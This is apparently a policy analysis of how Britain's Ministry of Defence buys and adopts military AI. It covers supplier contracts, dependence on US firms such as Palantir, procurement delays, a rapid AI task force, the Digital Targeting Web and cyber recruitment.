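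The ministry accepts nearly all of Cooke's diagnosis on paper, but she complains that little of it has reached the contracts. JSP 936 binds the ministry's own staff, while suppliers only have to do what their contracts require. If a contract includes no money for monitoring, that work depends on goodwill. The arena also has no permanent status, and there is no settled process for using its results in later checks. These gaps matter more now that some software can be bought through a three-month process.

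Cooke mostly proposes contract terms. A contract would specify in advance which signs should prompt retraining, such as falling accuracy or incident reports, and who decides. A neutral third party would hold copies of the data and weights in case the supplier failed or refused access. These terms would burden small firms most, since a start-up's model may be its only valuable asset. Cooke recognises this and wants the ministry to review how its intellectual property rules affect smaller suppliers.

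One of her proposals would make defence faster. She would send only material updates, such as a new design or a new kind of mission, back through full approval, and exempt routine ones, such as retraining on fresh data for the same task. Hockenhull's "joint cycles of innovation" would need something like this, because a fix that takes three weeks to write is not much use if approval takes a year. The two kinds of update are hard to separate, though, because retraining on new data can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. Even a routine update therefore needs some testing before it goes to the front.

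### Depending on foreign suppliers

Events have since tested Hockenhull's belief that commercial networks are robust because their owners need to keep customers connected. *Ukraine Shows Why We Can’t Trust Palantir* (Cellan-Jones, 2026) describes accusations that Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, had imposed speed limits that stopped Ukraine from tracking Russian drones. Musk replied that the American government owns and controls Starshield, the military version, and that any limits on it are up to the US military and ultimately the president. If so, Ukraine depends on a foreign government as well as a foreign company, and a government can have reasons to cut off a customer that a business would not have.

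Britain could lose access to American AI, or to updates for it, without anyone building the "kill switch" that people in Westminster talk about. If a model runs on a supplier's computers abroad, the supplier can cut off access by closing the account. If it runs on British computers, it will keep working, but the supplier can stop sending updates, or the US government can refuse an export licence. Switching to another product is also hard once the ministry has arranged its data, training and working habits around one.

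The United States has already restricted access to the most advanced AI systems and asked companies to hold back new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to *Locked in*, a report by the London think tank IPPR. IPPR now considers it a realistic possibility that Britain could lose access to critical systems. In *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Saran (2026) concluded from American restrictions involving the AI company Anthropic that Britain cannot rely on its allies. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) is milder, saying that access to American technology "may be less stable or come with more strings".

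Three large deals show how exposed the ministry is:

- Google Cloud has the £400 million contract for a "sovereign" cloud that Hockenhull welcomed.
- In December 2025 the American data company Palantir won a three-year contract worth £240 million. Progressive International's *The great Ministry of Defence to Palantir pipeline* (2026), which carries reporting by openDemocracy, says that the ministry awarded it without a tender and that it was more than three times larger than any of Palantir's earlier contracts there. It covers data analysis for "critical strategic, tactical and live operational decision making".
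- A £900 million framework for ASGARD, which Cooke describes, has 26 suppliers, half of them small or medium-sized British firms. A framework usually sets the terms for later orders, so the full sum may never be spent.

Palantir attracts the most criticism. *The Palantir pipeline* (Young, Cadwalladr and Tucker, 2026) reports that the company holds £670 million of contracts across the British government and has hired more than 30 senior officials, which transparency experts call an "acute" corruption risk. An earlier article, *‘It beggars belief’* (Young and Cadwalladr, 2026), quotes two anonymous senior engineers working with the ministry who consider the company a national security threat. Ministers say the government still owns its data, but other experts in the article answer that Palantir could build its own picture of the population anyway, and could infer state secrets. They are not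 reported as giving evidence that the company has done so.

When the government announced a partnership with Palantir, John Healey, then Defence Secretary, called it "a major vote of confidence" in British technology. In *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, the UK government also promised that Palantir would base its European defence business in London and help British start-ups sell to America. These may be good reasons to welcome the investment, but they don't establish who could switch the software off.

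Hockenhull's warning about vendor lock-in and his call for shared standards are a more relevant answer. JSP 936 serves a similar aim by directing officials to assess foreign export controls so that Britain keeps the freedom to "maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI". Both fit Tinline's (2026) view in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch* that American technology reduces Britain's sovereignty, but Britain can develop advanced systems without giving up its autonomy or the alliance.

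In a University of Surrey white paper, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski say they think Britain has almost no chance of matching American and Chinese spending on the most advanced models, so it should concentrate on running them locally. That would protect the forces against suddenly losing access, but it would not guarantee them the next version. Knighton says military leaders should update their assumptions about AI every six months. By that standard, a model that received no updates after a quarrel with Washington would be badly out of date within a year or two.

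Buying from British firms helps less than it seems to, because a start-up in Bristol may have built its product on an American model running in an American data centre. Cooke therefore wants suppliers of larger AI systems to disclose which models and components they use and in which countries the computing happens. Until they do, ministers cannot know how much of the ASGARD framework would keep working if America imposed restrictions. Britain should learn sooner how free it is to change supplier, because Palantir's £240 million contract expires around the end of 2028 and the ministry will have to find out whether any other company could take over the work.

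## Is Britain behind, what slows it, and have his remedies worked?

How long Britain can spend on better contracts and longer tests depends partly on whether it is behind the countries Hockenhull worried about. He wanted people to judge British defence by whether it was moving faster than its adversaries. But Dr Keith Dear told a House of Commons Defence Committee inquiry into military AI that the Ministry of Defence did no formal benchmarking of Britain's defence AI against that of allies or adversaries. The ministry therefore had no way of applying Hockenhull's test. In its report, *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025), the committee asked the ministry to start benchmarking.

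### Is Britain slower than China and Russia?

The committee called the gap between Britain and the leaders, America and China, "significant", but its figures were for AI in general, including civilian work. The Chinese government spent more than four times as much on AI as the British government did, and China had far more supercomputing power. But China's economy is roughly five times the size of Britain's, so if the spending ratio is close to four, the two governments spent a similar share of their economies on AI. China can afford to buy more military AI than Britain, but these figures don't show whether its soldiers get working software any sooner.

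Announcements are an even worse guide. The House of Commons Defence Committee found a "say-do gap" between the ministry's statements on AI and its actions. One submission contrasted how often policy speeches mentioned AI with the very small number of AI contracts. Ranking Britain by its 2022 strategy would have placed it too high, and Chinese strategies deserve the same scepticism.

The best comparison would measure how many units have AI systems in daily use, how often those systems are updated and how well they work under jamming, but armed forces have good reason to keep this secret. The committee found some evidence that Russia uses AI to identify targets in loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to attack, but it said Russian use was hard to verify. It knew more about Ukraine, where some drones can find and hit a target after jamming cuts their link to the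 pilot. Even there, much of the AI had a limited or supporting role.

The evidence on Russian adaptation is a little better. Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the committee in 2024 that a new drone lasts only a few weeks before the other side learns to defeat it. He said Britain did not move quickly enough "to play that game, let alone win it". If he is right, Russian units adapt in weeks, while a large British purchase takes years.

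But Russia is at war and Britain isn't, and some of Russia's advantage is probably what any army gains when an enemy is destroying its equipment every day. The historian Sir Hew Strachan later told MPs that in both world wars the whole procurement process took months, the UK Defence Journal reported. Russia does not seem to have been ahead before the invasion. In the *Chief of Defence Staff speech at London Tech Week*, Sir Richard Knighton suggested that the war might have gone differently if Russia had possessed the AI targeting tools that America has since used against Iran. Without them, Russia failed to find the air defences that Ukraine had moved and hidden. Knighton gave weaker evidence of what adversaries do with AI today, citing the hundreds of hostile replies he gets on X, which he thinks mostly come from Russian bots.

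Hockenhull was probably right that Russia now changes cheap battlefield equipment faster than Britain does. He may be right about China too, but the published figures aren't enough to tell. Either way, Britain is slow by its own standards. Knighton said in June 2026 that the forces' uses of AI "remain small scale and to some extent experimental", four years after the ministry promised to adopt it "at pace and scale".

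### What holds the ministry up

Hockenhull blamed officials who worry about acting and forget that waiting also does harm. Simona Soare, a professor at Lancaster University, told the committee much the same: British defence tries to avoid "regret", meaning purchases that go wrong, and overlooks the military capability it loses by being too cautious.

This caution differs from the safeguards that campaigners want. An official who fears a hostile audit of a failed project may delay a payroll program as readily as a targeting tool. The committee chose not to take evidence on the safety of AI weapons because a Lords committee had just covered it, so its report can't show that safety checks were the obstacle. JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, came out in November 2024, so it can't have caused the delays that witnesses described that February and March. It could slow later projects,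 and the MPs noticed that it contained little about pace.

Old computer systems are a better-documented cause of slow AI adoption. A model that searches secret satellite pictures has to run on computers cleared to hold them. The ministry planned to have cloud computing for Secret material by the end of 2022 but missed that date. Palantir, which wanted to sell the ministry software, told the inquiry that the new target was the end of 2024. A senior official replied that a Secret cloud on the ministry's own premises had been running since early 2023, but did not say what it did for AI.

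The problem persisted after the inquiry. Mivy James, the ministry's chief technology officer, said in *‘I worry about our ability to go fast enough’* (Aldane, 2026) that defence had many of the parts of its Digital Backbone, the shared cloud, networks and data services that other systems rely on, but still had to connect them. Her colleagues had made the most progress at fixed sites and on less sensitive systems. They were now turning to highly classified work and to forces in the field, where many of Hockenhull's people operated.

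James also said it is often easier to buy "shiny new things" than to move off an old system, and each addition can make the whole harder to run. This complicates Hockenhull's case, because a ministry that bought faster without retiring anything could end up slower. But when asked what keeps her awake, James said it was whether defence can go fast enough.

Military data can also be hard to obtain and use. A start-up that wants to train software on drone video from army exercises may find that a contractor holds the video or that nobody has labelled it. Both the people who label the video and the start-up's engineers need security clearance. Andrew van der Lem of Faculty AI, a British supplier, told MPs that if clearance is slow, "you cannot have a non-traditional supplier provide a solution". His company said clearances had recently improved, but getting the ministry to certify a small firm's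 computers was still a serious obstacle.

A shortage of skills makes these problems worse. Much of the expertise was in the defence laboratory and the Defence AI Centre, while project owners in the navy, army and air force had the power to buy. The centre's head held one-star rank, the lowest of the senior ranks, and some witnesses weren't sure whether the centre had a building. About forty of the ministry's leaders had taken a digital course, which then covered AI in a single session.

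In *The Say-Do Gaps in Defence*, Stringer (2026) puts most of the blame on approvals. He recalls a complaint by Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, Knighton's predecessor, about video calls with 20 or 30 people who could each say no but would never have to answer for the result. An earlier reform programme, Defence Design, boasted that senior staff had spent 50,000 hours in its workshops. Labour replaced it with a plan to make named individuals responsible for results. The new structure formally began work in April 2025, but eight months later Stringer thought much of the old one was still running under new names. He advised Labour on the plan, so he has a stake in this.

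His most telling example is a British team that took weeks to fit a modern Western missile to an old Soviet attack aircraft for Ukraine, when similar work at home takes years. Britain evidently had the skill already, and the team had now been given permission to use it. But Ukraine was already fighting for survival and bore most of the risk. Software for analysing British intelligence would also have to connect to the ministry's older networks, which the team's work did not.

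Approvals therefore seem to delay the contract, while old systems and poor data delay the use of what the ministry has bought. Caution contributes much more to the first delay than to the second. Even if Hockenhull had persuaded every official to take more risks, the ministry would still have lacked computers that could run some good software.

### Faster contracts and a task force

The Strategic Defence Review set three time limits for reaching a contract: two years for major equipment such as ships, one year for upgrades, and three months for software, drones and other commercial products. These are demanding targets for a ministry that averaged 6.5 years on its larger projects. But a soldier may not have a usable product until long after the contract is signed.

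The review's 10 per cent share for novel technology is meant to stop overspending on older programmes from using up money for new ideas. The MPs had found that the ministry was good at experiments but bad at turning successful prototypes into equipment that the forces use widely, so they asked for a fund specifically for that step. A spending target doesn't solve that problem, since the ministry could meet it by paying for more prototypes.

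Small suppliers had apparently noticed little improvement by October 2026. Mike Martin, a Liberal Democrat on the Defence Committee, says he meets one or two of them a week and keeps hearing the same story. They join a framework, which is delayed, and then the competition is delayed too. After several years, they have spent £100,000 without getting an order. In Forces News' *Lack of MOD procurement reform absolutely influenced defence spending, says MP*, he adds that some are leaving Britain or looking for contracts abroad. Firms with a grievance are the most likely to seek out an MP, so his account is weak evidence of how common the problem is. But Stringer heard similar complaints and says staff at the large manufacturers agree in private.

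The late publication of the Defence Investment Plan added to the delay. techUK (2026), which represents technology suppliers, welcomed the plan as "genuine progress", but the IFS's *Initial response to the Defence Investment Plan* (2026) says that how the government will pay for it remains a "key challenge". The politicians behind the reforms have also left their posts. According to Drone Wars UK, John Healey resigned as Defence Secretary in the summer of 2026. Dan Jarvis succeeded him, and Wes Streeting soon replaced Jarvis. This turnover supports Hockenhull's complaint that Britain keeps moving its senior people on.

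Knighton's answer was the Rapid AI Delivery Task Force, which he announced on 10 June 2026. It reports directly to him, can recruit outside the normal rules and can sign contracts without several layers of approval. When someone blocks it, staff can take the problem straight to senior decision-makers. He gave it four jobs:

- combine intelligence from many sources;
- map the radio and radar signals around a force;
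- automate planning, starting at the Permanent Joint Headquarters;
- make swarms of AI-controlled drones usable.

This comes close to testing Stringer's explanation, because it removes the approvals but leaves most of the old technology in place. Knighton said the task force had already sped up the delivery of AI models for detecting objects underwater, but he gave no dates or performance figures. He also said that combining intelligence was hard on legacy systems, which suggests the task force will run into James's problem too. He acknowledged that four projects would not spread AI across defence. At a conference that April, a delegate had said it was the fourth year running he had heard speakers call for urgent action.

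### The Digital Targeting Web as a test of partnership

Hockenhull's ideas about industry got their largest trial in the Digital Targeting Web, which his command led. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, or POST, illustrates how it should work with an imaginary attack on a British island base:

1. A Royal Navy ship detects a group of enemy drones and destroys some of them.
2. The web sends data on the rest to a nearby headquarters.
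3. Staff there confirm the threat and order an RAF jet to shoot the drones down.
4. The base receives the same information and prepares its own defences in case the jet misses any.

The ship is the sensor, the staff are the deciders and the jet is the "effector", the military's word for whatever acts on the target. AI would help combine the data and suggest which weapon to use, and people would decide.

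Much of the difficulty is in the second step. The ship, the headquarters and the jet may use different networks with different rules about who can see what. If someone combines a secret satellite picture with an ordinary radar track, the system has to determine who may see the result. It also has to keep working when the enemy jams the connection. Officials put these and other unsolved problems to companies in the Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026).

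Hockenhull said in 2025 that there would be no single contract for the web. He described three existing systems, the army's ASGARD, the navy's Strike Net and the air force's NEXUS, as parts of it. A company selling one complete product would have had to replace or take control of those systems, and every later sensor and weapon would have had to fit that company's design. He planned a series of smaller investments, with a large increase in 2027.

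The ministry has kept to his position on supplier lock-in. It wants to own the web's "ontologies", the shared definitions that programs use to identify things such as missile launchers. If a supplier owned them, a rival's software might receive the data but be unable to interpret it. Work on the army's part of the web is also spread across many companies. Computer Weekly names Oracle, BT, Faculty AI, Plextek and Deloitte among the ASGARD suppliers.

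When the web is bought in pieces, companies struggle to see what is on offer. In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* announced a government investment of more than £1 billion. That September, one large American firm came specifically to sell into the web at the arms fair where Hockenhull asked companies for their best ideas. According to Stringer, officials admitted at the end of an hour-long meeting that the £1 billion was still provisional. Hockenhull therefore couldn't promise the money to the companies he was inviting to become partners.

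*UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the £1.8 billion for the web in the June 2026 investment plan is additional money, and that soldiers used the web as part of ASGARD in an exercise in May 2026. The ministry is due to deliver a first working version by the end of 2026. The review set 2027 as the delivery date for the web, and Hockenhull expected it to transform British warfighting by 2030. All three dates depend on the Digital Backbone, which has run late. Ukraine already has a comparable system called Delta, and its government says Delta supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

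The fullest outside assessment, RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, published in November 2026, finds that the project has made significant progress and has strong foundations, though gaps remain. Hockenhull told companies in 2023 that a team in his command would set common standards, but three years later RUSI was still urging the ministry to publish the web's standards and overall technical design. He said in 2025 that his command had the authority to make the services' targeting systems fit together, but RUSI thinks the web's leaders need more authority and resources to bring budgets and organisations into line. RUSI also wants regular channels between the ministry and industry, to reduce reliance on informal relationships.

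That last point is central to his idea of partnership. He wanted to move beyond "transactional" contracts, but a start-up that doesn't know the right officer may be better off with published standards and an open competition. Britain had also tried to connect its sensors and weapons before, in a drive called Network Enabled Capability. RUSI's *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web* dates that drive to more than two decades before the web. The web will pass Hockenhull's test if the ministry can replace one supplier's software with another's and keep the rest running. RUSI's call for exercises at realistic scale suggests that no one has yet held one.

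### Bursaries and direct entry

Efforts to build skills have shown promising results, but on a very small scale. Besides the 100 pilot bursaries, about 40 people joined the first group to enter military cyber jobs directly, and one dropped out. The ministry wanted these recruits in operational roles by the end of 2025, much sooner than the traditional army route would have allowed. It also dropped the requirement to handle weapons or serve in dangerous places, which may attract people who would never have considered joining the forces.

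The ministry has never made clear how large the shortage is, so it is hard to say how much of it 40 people fill. The MPs found very little information on what AI skills the ministry thought it needed. In November 2026, RUSI was still telling the ministry to address shortfalls in digital skills among those who design, check and run the Digital Targeting Web.

Losing only one recruit in training is a good start, but keeping cyber operators will be harder once they are experienced and technology companies offer them far more money. Stringer knew four outstanding RAF officers who had left early, all for firms working on military AI, and he says nobody from the team that fitted the missile for Ukraine is still in uniform. They left partly out of frustration, and he thinks the RAF failed to recognise success outside its standard career paths, which higher pay for cyber recruits won't fix.

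Hockenhull would not have been surprised that they left. He expected most of his own recruits to go by the age of 25, but his plan depended on some of them coming back. Simon Harwood of the defence company Leonardo told MPs that careers moving between industry and the forces had been tried before and had proved difficult. A 17-year-old who took one of the first bursaries in 2023 will turn 25 in about 2031, so it will be some years before anyone knows whether Hockenhull's version works better.
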